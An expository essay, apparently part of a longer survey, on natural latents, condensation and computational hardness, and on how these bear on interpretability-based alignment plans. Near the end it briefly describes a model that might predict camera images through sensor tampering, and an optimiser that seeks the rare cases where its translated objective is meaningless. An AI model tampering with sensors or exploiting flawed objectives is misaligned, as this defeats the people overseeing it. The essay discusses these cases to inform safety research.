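The biased coin shows why approximate latents need a second definition. Two long batches of flips are independent given the bias, and they yield nearly the same estimate of it. But neither batch determines the bias to many decimal places, so H(Λ|X) is large. A stochastic natural latent only has to satisfy a weaker redundancy condition: once we know X, learning Y tells us little more about Λ, and vice versa. The total error is then

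S(Λ) = I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X).

A deterministic natural latent has to meet the original condition, with H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y) in place of the last two terms.

The weaker definition still supports a form of translation. If W is any mediator, and W and Λ depend on X and Y through separate randomness, the earlier proof gives

I(Λ;X,Y|W) ≤ I(X;Y|W) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X).

Someone who knows W thus learns little more about the observations from Λ. Any irrelevant noise in Λ remains untranslated.

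If someone proposes a latent for a table, we can compute its errors with a few sums. Finding the best latent is another matter. The smallest possible S is the amount of help needed in assisted common information, the relaxation of K that Banerjee expected to be much harder to compute than K. Expanding the terms also gives

S(Λ) = I(X,Y;Λ) + 2 I(X;Y|Λ) − I(X;Y).

If we require an exact mediator, the middle term is zero and the smallest total error is J − I(X;Y). Since I(X;Y) is easy to compute, finding this minimum is as hard as computing J, so it is NP-hard. If we require an exact redund, the best choice is the common part, with an error of I(X;Y) − K, which we can find in linear time.

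| Table | Best exact redund, I(X;Y) − K | Best exact mediator, J − I(X;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Three fair bits | 0 | 0 |
| Small table | 0.333 | 0.585 |
| Two blocks with noise 0.001 | 0.992 | at most 0.019 |
| Lines and points of the projective plane | 4.96 | 5.00 |

The noisy table does have a good deterministic latent, the block that contains X, with a total error of about 0.010 bits.

The hardness of J does not determine how hard it is to minimise S when both kinds of error are allowed. Huang and El Gamal's first solver for J can be used to minimise S, because its objective at κ = 2/3 is S up to a constant and a factor of 3, but it is only guaranteed to find a stationary point.

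If X takes few values, we can adapt the grid method that approximates J. We assign each value of Λ a distribution over X from a fixed grid and treat the probabilities P(λ,x,y) as unknowns. S is then convex in the unknowns, so for a fixed number of values of X we can approximate the minimum of S to within any ε in polynomial time.

Two trivial latents are always available. A constant has no redundancy error and a mediation error of I(X;Y), while a copy of Y is an exact mediator with a redundancy error of H(Y|X). As Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, points out, the best of these choices has an error of

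min{I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)}.

In the family of distributions that Gillen and Harwood tested numerically, the best deterministic latent was barely better than this. That latent was a copy when the variables were strongly correlated and a constant otherwise. Harwood suggests proving that no stochastic latent can have an error below a fixed fraction of this minimum. That cannot hold for every table, because with three fair bits the minimum is 1 bit and the natural latent A has no error.

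In a dataset with many variables, we can also look for a latent among the variables. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests searching for three variables where each nearly mediates between the other two, which makes any one of them a stochastic natural latent for the other two. With 1,000 variables there are about 166 million triples to test, which is feasible, but the search finds nothing if the latent is not among the recorded variables.

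### Resampling three or more variables

For three or more variables, Wentworth and Lorell found a construction that needs no search. For X = (X₁,X₂,X₃), the construction samples a new value X₁′ from the distribution of X₁ given X₂ and X₃. It samples X₂′ and X₃′ in the same way, each given the original values of the other two. The latent X′ consists of the three new values.

Suppose the three variables are batches of 500 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. To produce X₁′, we infer the bias from the other 1,000 rolls, sample a plausible value for it and simulate 500 new rolls. The new rolls have nearly the same bias as the old ones but different noise, so X′ reveals little about X beyond the bias.

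Suppose some stochastic latent Λ has a mediation error of at most ε_med, and given any single Xᵢ, the other variables add at most ε_red bits about Λ. The redundancy error of X′ is then at most

9ε_med + 7ε_red.

The proof has four steps:

1. X₁ nearly mediates between X₂ and X₃, because Λ does and X₁ reveals most of what there is to know about Λ. Precisely, I(X₂;X₃|X₁) ≤ ε_med + ε_red.
2. X₃′ has the same joint distribution with X₁ and X₂ as X₃ does, so I(X₂;X₃′|X₁) obeys the same bound.
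3. If Λ is known, X₃′ therefore says little more about X₁ and X₂. A short calculation gives I(X₃′;X₁,X₂|Λ) ≤ 3ε_med + 2ε_red, and adding this up for all three new values gives 9ε_med + 6ε_red.
4. Replacing Λ by a single variable Xᵢ costs another ε_red.

The bound on the mediation error follows from the bound on the redundancy error. For any i, the dependence between Xᵢ and the other variables given X′ is at most the redundancy error of X′ for Xᵢ. Xᵢ′ has the same joint distribution with the other variables as Xᵢ, so X′ contains at least as much information about them as Xᵢ does.

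When the distribution is given as a full table, every probability we need is a sum of entries, so we can construct X′ and compute its errors in polynomial time. The result also implies that if X′ has a redundancy error of δ, no latent has 9ε_med + 7ε_red below δ. When the distribution is given by a succinct description, however, drawing each Xᵢ′ requires conditional sampling, which can be intractable.

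Wentworth and Lorell tested the construction on 24 noisy measurements Xᵢ = θ + ½Zᵢ, where θ and the noises Zᵢ are independent standard Gaussian variables. For Gaussian variables, X′ takes only linear algebra on the covariances. The errors, in bits, were:

| | θ | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
| Redundancy, given one measurement | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Redundancy, given 23 measurements | 0.030 | 0.030 |

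So X′, which uses only the distribution of the measurements, is about as good as the variable that generated them. Neither is very redundant in a single measurement, because the other 23 measurements add ½ log₂(97/5) ≈ 2.139 bits of information about θ.

The proven bound is much looser than this comparison suggests. For n variables, the same argument gives coefficients of 3n and 2n + 1, or 72 and 49 for n = 24. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large batches. With three batches of eight measurements, the coefficients are 9 and 7 again, and the redundancy error is 0.778 bits for θ and 0.750 bits for X′. The bound then implies that every exact mediator has a redundancy error of at least 0.107 bits, about a seventh of θ's.

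Collecting more data doesn't bring the error down to zero. With two equal batches, the second adds about half a bit of information on θ however large the batches are, because doubling the data improves the estimate by about that much. Larger batches share more information, so the error shrinks only as a fraction of that shared information.

### Why two variables are harder

The proof needs a third variable, but Wentworth and Lorell hoped that a better proof would work with only two. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, from August 2025, they claimed a related result for two variables. Suppose both redundancy errors of a stochastic latent Λ are at most ε, and we draw a new latent Λ′ from the distribution of Λ given Y alone. Then I(Λ′;X|Y) is zero by construction, and they claimed that I(Λ′;Y|X) is at most 9ε.

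About two months later, Gillen and Harwood found counterexamples. The following table is a simple one, with a small probability c:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 1 − 2c | c |
| X = 1 | 0 | c |

Let Λ = X. This is an exact mediator, and its only error is H(X|Y) = 2c bits. Now draw Λ′ from the distribution of Λ given Y. If Y = 0, then Λ′ = 0, and if Y = 1, then Λ′ is a fair coin. When X = 0 and Y = 1, Λ′ is 1 half the time, which is very surprising to someone who knows only that X = 0. The surprise grows like log₂(1/c), so the error falls more slowly than c:

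| c | Error of Λ | Error of Λ′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 5.2 × 10⁻³ | 2.6 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.0 × 10⁻¹² | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10.1 |

The ratio has no upper limit. The claim assumed that every entry is positive, but putting a much smaller probability in the empty cell barely changes the errors. The same table shows that the construction of X′ has no constant-factor guarantee for two variables, because X₁′ is drawn in the same way as Λ′, so X′ has at least as large an error.

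Failures like this are easy to overlook in numerical work. Wentworth and Lorell had already seen similar ones and taken them for rounding errors, and Gillen spent a day looking for a bug before believing the result.

The mistake was to approximate the Kullback–Leibler divergence by a squared Euclidean distance, which is accurate if the two distributions have nearly equal entries. Before this step, the proof makes Λ blank most of the time, which shrinks all the errors by the same factor. But blanking also multiplies corresponding entries by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. If one entry is a hundred times the other, the approximation is off by a factor of about 2.2, however small both become.

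Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, showed that resampling does work for two variables when error is measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence compares each of two distributions with their average, and its square root satisfies the triangle inequality. Each error of the resampled latent is at most five times the sum of the original errors. But the divergence is never more than 1 bit, so the bound is informative only if the original errors add up to less than 0.2 bits. The result also doesn't give a method for finding a latent, because resampling needs one to start with.

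### From stochastic to deterministic latents

Deterministic latents are simpler to use, because the theorem then bounds the entropy of the whole variable, including any noise. In the exact case, requiring determinism loses nothing, because whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, the common part is a deterministic one. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does an approximate deterministic one, with errors only a few times larger.

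The biased coin shows why this is difficult. Rounding the bias can make it nearly deterministic, but coarse rounding leaves the batches dependent, and fine rounding leaves the last digits uncertain. A proof has to show that some compromise always works.

The August 2025 proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* first resampled the latent to make one redundancy error zero. It then considered a latent for which reducing any one error would increase another. For such a latent, any two values that can occur with the same observation give the same distribution of one observed variable, so they can be merged. Merging all such values makes the latent a function of the observations. But the first step relied on the false resampling claim, and Wentworth and Lorell could not repair it.

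Lorell published a new proof in August 2026, which language models had helped to produce and the proof checker Lean had verified. It covers any two variables with finitely many values, without requiring positive probabilities. For some constant C, there is always a function Γ of X and Y such that

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · S(Λ)

for every stochastic latent Λ. The first proof had C = 1771. Others soon reduced this to 698, 517 and 96, and then to less than 7 in a proof that Lean also checked. Gillen and Harwood's experiments had suggested that the true value might be about 2, and 2 is enough if X and Y are both binary. In general, however, a computer-assisted counterexample shows that C must be greater than 2. For more than two variables there is a similar theorem, with a constant that depends on their number.

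The theorem bounds the sum of the errors, but we can't also require that the mediation error not increase. Let X and Y be fair bits that differ with probability 0.1, and let Λ reveal X with probability 0.01 and otherwise be blank. Its mediation error is 1% below I(X;Y), and its redundancy error is 0.0047 bits. A constant has a mediation error of I(X;Y), which is slightly too large. Every other function of X and Y has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, 100 times that of Λ. The gap arises because a stochastic latent can mix revealing X with revealing nothing in any proportion, which a function of X and Y can't do.

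The 2026 proof shows that a good Γ exists but gives no efficient way to find it, and Lorell names a constructive proof as a goal. Trying every way of grouping the positive entries of the table would mean checking more than ten billion groupings for just 16 entries. It isn't clear whether finding the best grouping is NP-hard.

The small table has six positive entries, so there are only 203 groupings to search, and a short argument makes even that search unnecessary. If Γ varies within a row, its redundancy error is at least 0.459 bits. If Γ is constant on each row but differs between the two rows, the error is 0.667 bits. A constant Γ has an error of only I(X;Y) = 1/3 bit, so it is the best deterministic latent. Since C is below 7, every stochastic latent for the small table therefore has a total error of more than 1/21 ≈ 0.048 bits.

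## Do alignment proposals built on abstractions need intractable quantities?

Wentworth and Lorell developed natural latents as part of a plan for aligning AI systems. If a person and an AI system both describe the world through natural latents of the same observations, each one's concepts determine the other's. The person could then specify a goal in terms that the system already represents. Whether the hardness results are an obstacle to this plan depends on what someone has to compute. Finding the best latent can be intractable even when checking a proposed one is easy, and some purposes require only that a good latent exists.

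### Finding human concepts inside a model

Wentworth's plan, described in *The Plan* (2023), is for researchers to learn enough about abstraction to read an AI system's internal concepts and choose a good goal from among them. They would then write that goal into the part of the system that searches for ways to achieve goals, a step he calls retargeting the search.

The hard part is deciding which internal structures are the concepts. Neurons, directions in activation space and low-rank components of weight matrices are easy to measure, but Wentworth regards each as a guess about where the concepts are. He hopes for a theorem showing that certain structures in any trained system tend to match the natural abstractions in its environment. Researchers would then know what to look for in both the system and the environment.

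Without that theorem, the plan doesn't yet define a quantity to compute. The 2025 update to *The Plan* describes natural latents as a major foothold and lists the questions they leave open. Two are about computation: how to work out high-level laws efficiently from low-level ones, and how to sample low-level details efficiently given the high-level summary.

An early experiment suggests that speed isn't the only obstacle. Wentworth looked for a simple probabilistic model (naive Bayes) embedded in differential equations that describe how *E. coli* respond to chemicals. The equations for the embedding were linear, so the search was tractable, but the result was extremely unstable numerically because the conditions left the embedding badly underdetermined. Similarly, interventions on neural networks have shown that several subspaces of one network can match the same algorithm perfectly.

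### Condensation

Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) studies how to organise information to answer questions without unnecessary reading. Demski's review of the paper, *Condensation*, compares this to running an information desk with a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it bears on. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only thing to minimise is the amount of text fetched. When a visitor asks two questions that depend on the same facts, the clerk fetches less text if those facts are in one shared notebook than if each question has its own copy.

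Formally, there are n given variables X₁, …, Xₙ. A model has a latent L_A for every non-empty set A of given variables, its scope, though most latents may be constants. Each Xᵢ must be a function of the latents whose scope includes it. The cost of asking about a set B of variables, which Eisenstat calls the conditioned score, is

cost(B) = Σ H(L_A | all latents whose scope strictly contains A),

where the sum runs over every scope A that overlaps B. The latents in the sum determine the variables in B, so the cost is never less than H(X_B), their joint entropy. A condensation is perfect if cost(B) = H(X_B) for every B.

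Kirchner gives a small example in *Elementary condensation* (2026). A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two equally likely words on that topic. We can store each word separately, store the topic once for all three, or wrongly treat the topic as shared by only words 2 and 3, so that word 1 needs its own copy.

| Question | Joint entropy | No shared latent | Topic shared by all three | Topic shared by words 2 and 3 |
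|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the model with the right scope is perfect.

Some distributions have no perfect condensation. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let X₃ be 1 exactly when they differ. In a perfect condensation, every latent is a function of each variable in its scope. Any two of these variables are independent, so any latent they share must be constant. Each variable then needs its own latent, and using these latents to describe all three takes 3 bits, although their joint entropy is only 2 bits.

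### How condensation relates to natural latents

Several comparisons in 2026 connected the two theories. If Λ is a natural latent with errors of at most ε, we can give Λ the scope that contains every variable and store each Xᵢ separately below it. Answering any question then takes at most 2ε bits more than the minimum. Conversely, the latents of a good condensation that contribute to more than one variable together form a weaker kind of natural latent, which we can still recover when any one variable is missing. Condensation can also describe information that only some of the variables share, such as the position of one cluster in a dataset with several.

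With two variables the connection is even closer. Let T be the shared latent of X and Y. The cheapest private latents are X and Y themselves, which cost H(X|T) and H(Y|T) bits. The excess over the minimum is then

- H(T|X) for a question about X,
- H(T|Y) for a question about Y, and
- I(X;Y|T) + H(T|X,Y) for a question about both.

If T is a function of X and Y, the last term is zero and the remaining terms are the three errors of a deterministic natural latent. A noisy T can't reduce the total, because fixing its random part at the best value gives a total at least as low. So two variables have a perfect condensation exactly when they have an exact natural latent, and the linear-time test for such a latent also finds the condensation. For the small table from the introduction, the smallest total excess is 1/3 bit, which a constant T achieves.

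Finding the least total excess is therefore the same problem as finding the best deterministic latent, whose difficulty is unknown. One variant, however, is NP-hard. If a question about both variables must take exactly H(X,Y) bits, then T has to be a mediator and a function of the pair, and the total excess to minimise is H(T) − I(X;Y). Bruno and Vaccaro's proof for the common entropy G also applies here, because in the tables they built, both X and the mediator that extracts a large rectangle are functions of the pair.

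### How closely do two condensations agree?

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a condensation of X and Y in which no question costs more than ε bits above the minimum. If their shared latents are T and T′, the inequality for mediators and redunds from the previous section gives

H(T|T′) ≤ H(T|X) + H(T|Y) + I(X;Y|T′) ≤ 3ε.

For more variables, Eisenstat proves that in two perfect condensations, given any set A, the latents whose scopes contain A in one condensation jointly determine those in the other, and vice versa. The two condensations may divide the information differently among the levels. A more general theorem covers imperfect models, where some information may have leaked into neighbouring scopes, so the theorem may need a somewhat larger group of latents in one model to recover a group in the other.

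In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat looks for conditions under which this theorem gives a simple answer. A model is an almost perfect condensation if it has few latents, a large enough part of a latent's scope nearly determines that latent, and groups of latents are nearly independent given the latents they share. Eisenstat outlines why two such models should match one to one when their scopes are also sufficiently different. Without that condition, a small set of latents in one model determines each latent in the other.

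In one example, each observation is the sum of rolls of two biased dice, each die contributes to many observations, and the latents are the unknown biases. Eisenstat calls such examples somewhat artificial and doubts that the colours at different points in a visual scene have this kind of condensation. For instance, we may need to see the area around a branch to infer the shape of a tree, so the scopes of "branch" and "tree" are not different enough for a one-to-one match.

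A random walk gives an example of a weaker match. At every step the position moves up or down by 1. If we know the position at step 500, the walk before it and the walk after it are independent, so this position is a good top-level latent. We can then split each half in the same way. Another agent may split the walk at step 510 instead, and neither choice is wrong. The two positions typically differ by about √10 ≈ 3, so knowing one narrows down the other without determining it. But a few variables in the first agent's model nearly determine each variable in the second agent's.

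### Can anyone compute a condensation?

Eisenstat's paper gives no algorithm for finding such a model. Checking a model against a full table takes time polynomial in the table's size, because there are 2ⁿ − 1 questions and a table for n variables with at least two values each has at least 2ⁿ entries. This doesn't help with text, where fifty words already give about 10¹⁵ questions.

Kirchner computed the score for features of small language models, and the main tests used passages of eight words. The method takes features from the network's activations, turns each into a yes-or-no variable and defines its scope as the word positions it correlates with. Kirchner mainly compared features from sparse autoencoders, which extract features that are rarely active, with features from principal component analysis (PCA), which extracts the directions of greatest variation.

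On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible improvement over storing each word separately. It also did better than PCA on the openings of children's stories, but PCA did better when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared first. Four features that each recognise one word give about 0.56 bits about that choice, while four that are each active for a fifth of the words can give up to 2.9 bits. The score is therefore a sensible way to compare representations, but Kirchner did not test the theory's central claim, that two representations with good scores contain the same concepts.

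Demski suggests designing machine-learning models that resemble condensation, so that their structure is easier to interpret from the start. Kirchner mentions using the score as a training objective but has not tried it. Neither gives a design for a world model with an agreement guarantee. Demski also points out that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, since the clerk can follow any instructions in a notebook, however much computation they take.

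*A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* (2026) describes an algorithmic version that uses programs in place of random variables. A main program can look up shorter strings in a list, and each question is scored by the length of what remains after deleting as many strings as possible without changing the answer. This overcounts pieces of information smaller than one bit. A thousand random bits of which 70% are ones contain about 881 bits of information, but storing each in its own string takes at least 1,000 bits. *Condensation and relevance* (2026) proposes assigning different lengths to symbols, so that a likely outcome can count as less than one bit, but leaves the details open. Even with that change, finding the shortest programs would be uncomputable, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

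### Does translation depend on finding the optimum?

The worry is that two agents with limited computing power may settle on different latents and be unable to translate between them. Agreement theorems apply to latents near the optimum, but finding the optimum is NP-hard in the worst case.

| | Finding the best | Checking a candidate | Does a good one exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural latent of a table | Linear time if an exact one exists; otherwise difficulty unknown | Polynomial time | Not for every table |
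| Condensation of a table | NP-hard if the joint question must have its minimum cost | Polynomial time | Not for every table |
| Wentworth's plan | Not yet precisely defined | Possible for proposed latents, with limits | Depends on a theorem nobody has proved |

The agreement theorems depend on the size of the errors, not on whether a latent is optimal. If Alice's and Bob's latents both have small errors, they can translate between them even if better latents exist. If every latent has large errors, finding the best one may not help. For the projective plane from an earlier section, a random line X and a random point Y on it are both optimal mediators, with J = G = log₂ 993, but each leaves 5 bits of the other undetermined. So Alice and Bob could each find an optimum using unlimited computing power and still have latents that don't translate.

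The hardness results also concern quantities that translation may not need. An exact mediator with the least information is NP-hard to find, but a translation theorem that allows small errors doesn't require one. The approximation errors that Bruno and Vaccaro rule out for J shrink as the table grows, so a latent that misses the optimum by that much would be just as useful as the optimum. With three or more variables, resampling constructs a latent from a full table in polynomial time. Its redundancy error can be several times as large as the best latent's errors, but the resampled latent is still good enough if the best latent's errors are tiny.

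So the argument fails as stated, but part of the worry remains. If good latents exist but are hard to find, one agent may find one that the other misses. This is most likely when finding the shared information takes a lot of computing power. In the earlier example of two strings generated from a secret 256-bit seed, an agent with the seed sees one latent behind both strings, but to an agent without it the strings look random and unrelated, so a constant seems to be a perfectly good natural latent.

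Wentworth gives a reason to think that much of the physical world is different. In a gas, every collision magnifies any uncertainty about the molecules' motion, so soon only conserved quantities such as the total energy help to predict the gas's later state. Even a superintelligent observer would need nearly exact knowledge of the initial conditions to do better. Weak and strong reasoners with limited information therefore tend towards the same summary. But this argument relies on chaos destroying information, so it doesn't cover encrypted messages, computer programs or other things whose structure survives but takes a lot of computation to find.

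### Has training already done the search?

Training is an enormous search, so a trained network may already contain the useful latents, leaving researchers only to find them. How much this helps depends on what training can find. A commenter on the 2025 update to *The Plan* points out that methods such as gradient descent search only a small neighbourhood of the current solution. If 1,000 pieces must be in place before any of them is useful, the commenter informally estimates that training takes on the order of e^(1000c) steps, where c is a constant that depends on the method. If the network can learn the solution in useful chunks of at most 50 pieces, the exponent falls to 50c.

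Learning the parity of a hidden subset of bits is a known example of a task that gradient descent can't learn one part at a time. The parity is simple to describe, but knowing only part of the subset doesn't help predict it. So a latent can be useful and compact even though no ordinary network learns it. But two networks trained by similar methods have similar gaps in what they can learn, which may make their concepts more alike than in the worst case.

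Finding a concept inside the network requires another search. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, considers how hard this search is. The group wants explanations specific enough to reveal whether a model predicts that a camera will show a face because a person is there or because someone will tamper with the camera. If an explanation never has more parameters than the model, an exhaustive search for the explanation would take no longer than an exhaustive search for the model.

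ARC gives a counterexample to that assumption. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that follow a rule that takes perhaps 200 bits to describe. Explaining a correlation between distant cells may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells, so the explanation is longer than the rule. But the pattern matters only if it appears often enough in random starting positions, so a search for patterns that uses as much computation as the simulation would find it.

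ARC conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. It says it has neither a strong argument that this holds in the worst case nor a convincing counterexample. ARC also thinks that retargeting the search would require a qualitatively different kind of interpretability, so proving the conjecture wouldn't be enough for Wentworth's plan.

### Checking a candidate

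Wentworth now expects that people will typically use natural latents as a test. They would find some internal signal by whatever method works, then check whether it satisfies the conditions for a natural latent over some choice of variables. This does not require searching for an optimum. Wentworth says it is still a big open question whether such checks should rely on samples or on the network's internal mechanism.

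The two halves of the definition are very different to check from samples. To check redundancy, we can train a model to predict Λ from X. Its average log loss is never less than H(Λ|X), so a low loss on fresh data is good evidence that the redundancy error is small.

Mediation has no such test. As with entropy, samples that look random may come from a fixed list so long that no entry appears twice in the sample. If the list consists of pairs of strings (X, Y), each X determines its Y, so a constant that looks like an exact mediator can have an error of dozens of bits. Ruling this out requires some assumption about the source. Even access to the program that generates the data doesn't always help, because mutual information can be hard to estimate from a circuit.

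Some model designs guarantee mediation. If a model draws an internal state W and then generates X and Y from W with separate randomness, W is an exact mediator in the model's own distribution. Let R = f(X) be a human concept that someone can recognise from X, and suppose Y also nearly determines R. The inequality for mediators and redunds gives H(R|W) ≤ H(R|Y), and we can check that H(R|Y) is small by training a predictor on the model's samples.

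In this case there is even a fast translation, which finds the value of R for a state w by generating an X from w and applying f. Two X's generated independently from the same w give different answers with probability at most 0.7 · H(R|Y), so when H(R|Y) is 0.01 bits they disagree less than 1% of the time. The translation requires only running the model and recognising the concept, not computing J, G or an optimal latent.

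However, this works only under favourable conditions. A language model generates each word in light of the earlier ones, so two later passages need not be independent given its state at an earlier point. Retargeting would also require knowing which part of the state to edit, and the method only reads the concept's value. Finally, the concept has to be recognisable in each observation. In ARC's example, a successful forgery looks the same on camera as a real person, so the image doesn't determine whether a person is there.

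### When is an approximate translation good enough?

Wentworth argues that approximation is harmless if it is robust. If a system maximises an objective that is within ε of the true one for every possible outcome, the outcome it chooses has a true value within 2ε of the best, because the error can raise the chosen outcome's score by at most ε and lower the best outcome's score by at most ε. But if the objective is badly wrong for some outcomes, the system may seek out exactly those.

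The theorems on natural latents don't provide this kind of guarantee, because entropies are averages. Suppose R is a yes-or-no concept with H(R|W) = 0.01 bits. W may determine R in 99% of situations and give no information about it in the other 1%. This translation is excellent for describing typical situations, but if the system searches for situations in which the translated concept is "yes", it may end up in the 1% where that answer is meaningless. A smaller average error makes such situations rarer but doesn't rule them out, and a checker that uses samples may miss them.

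### What complexity theory says about related tasks

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) comes closest to covering the search inside a network. It examines how hard it is to find circuits, parts of a network that account for its behaviour, in multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. Finding the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network on one given input is NP-hard. Many of the problems studied stay intractable even when features such as the size of the circuit are small, and also when an approximate answer is enough.

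Weaker goals can be easy to reach. For example, we can look for a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron whose removal would make it insufficient, rather than the smallest sufficient circuit. Suppose we list the neurons in any order and remove them one at a time. The whole network is sufficient and the empty one isn't, so at some point a removal makes the circuit insufficient. Binary search finds such a removal among a million neurons in about 20 tests. The circuit just before that removal may be far from the smallest, just as a useful latent may be far from the best.

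Checking can be hard as well. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) asks when we can remove an input from a decision system without changing any of its decisions. If the system is a circuit that takes any combination of yes-or-no inputs, checking a single removal is coNP-complete. We can disprove a wrong removal with two combinations that differ only in the removed input but lead to different decisions, while a correct removal may have no short proof. For example, suppose a system outputs 1 only when an extra input z is 1 and a logical formula is true of the other inputs. Removing z is safe exactly when no assignment makes the formula true.

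If some combinations of inputs can't occur, there may be several minimal sets of inputs to keep. Finding a set within a given size limit is then complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and coNP and is probably larger than both. Given a full table, a fast algorithm can find a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm given a circuit can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than Λ/log Λ, where Λ is the length of the whole description. This is true even when every combination can occur.

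Simas also tests a classifier that recognises digits from 16 image blocks with four possible values each. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks are enough to preserve every decision, but preserving every decision on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images takes 15. Relying on the held-out images would therefore have led to the removal of four blocks that matter. The full check was feasible because the classifier is a decision tree, whose branches divide the possible images into boxes with one decision each, so Simas could compare pairs of boxes instead of going through the images one by one. This suggests that it may be easier to build systems whose latents people can check than to check the latents of an arbitrary network.

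*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how much N agents, some of them human, must communicate to agree to within ε on M objectives with high probability. Nayebi proves that in the worst case this amount grows with both M and N, however much computing power the agents have. The theorems on natural latents avoid this requirement by assuming that the agents already make the same predictions about the same variables. Agents that start with different predictions would have to reach that agreement first. Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives instead of trying to encode all human values. Nayebi also finds that when there are many possible situations and few samples, rare situations with large losses go unseen, so oversight should concentrate on the cases that matter most for safety.
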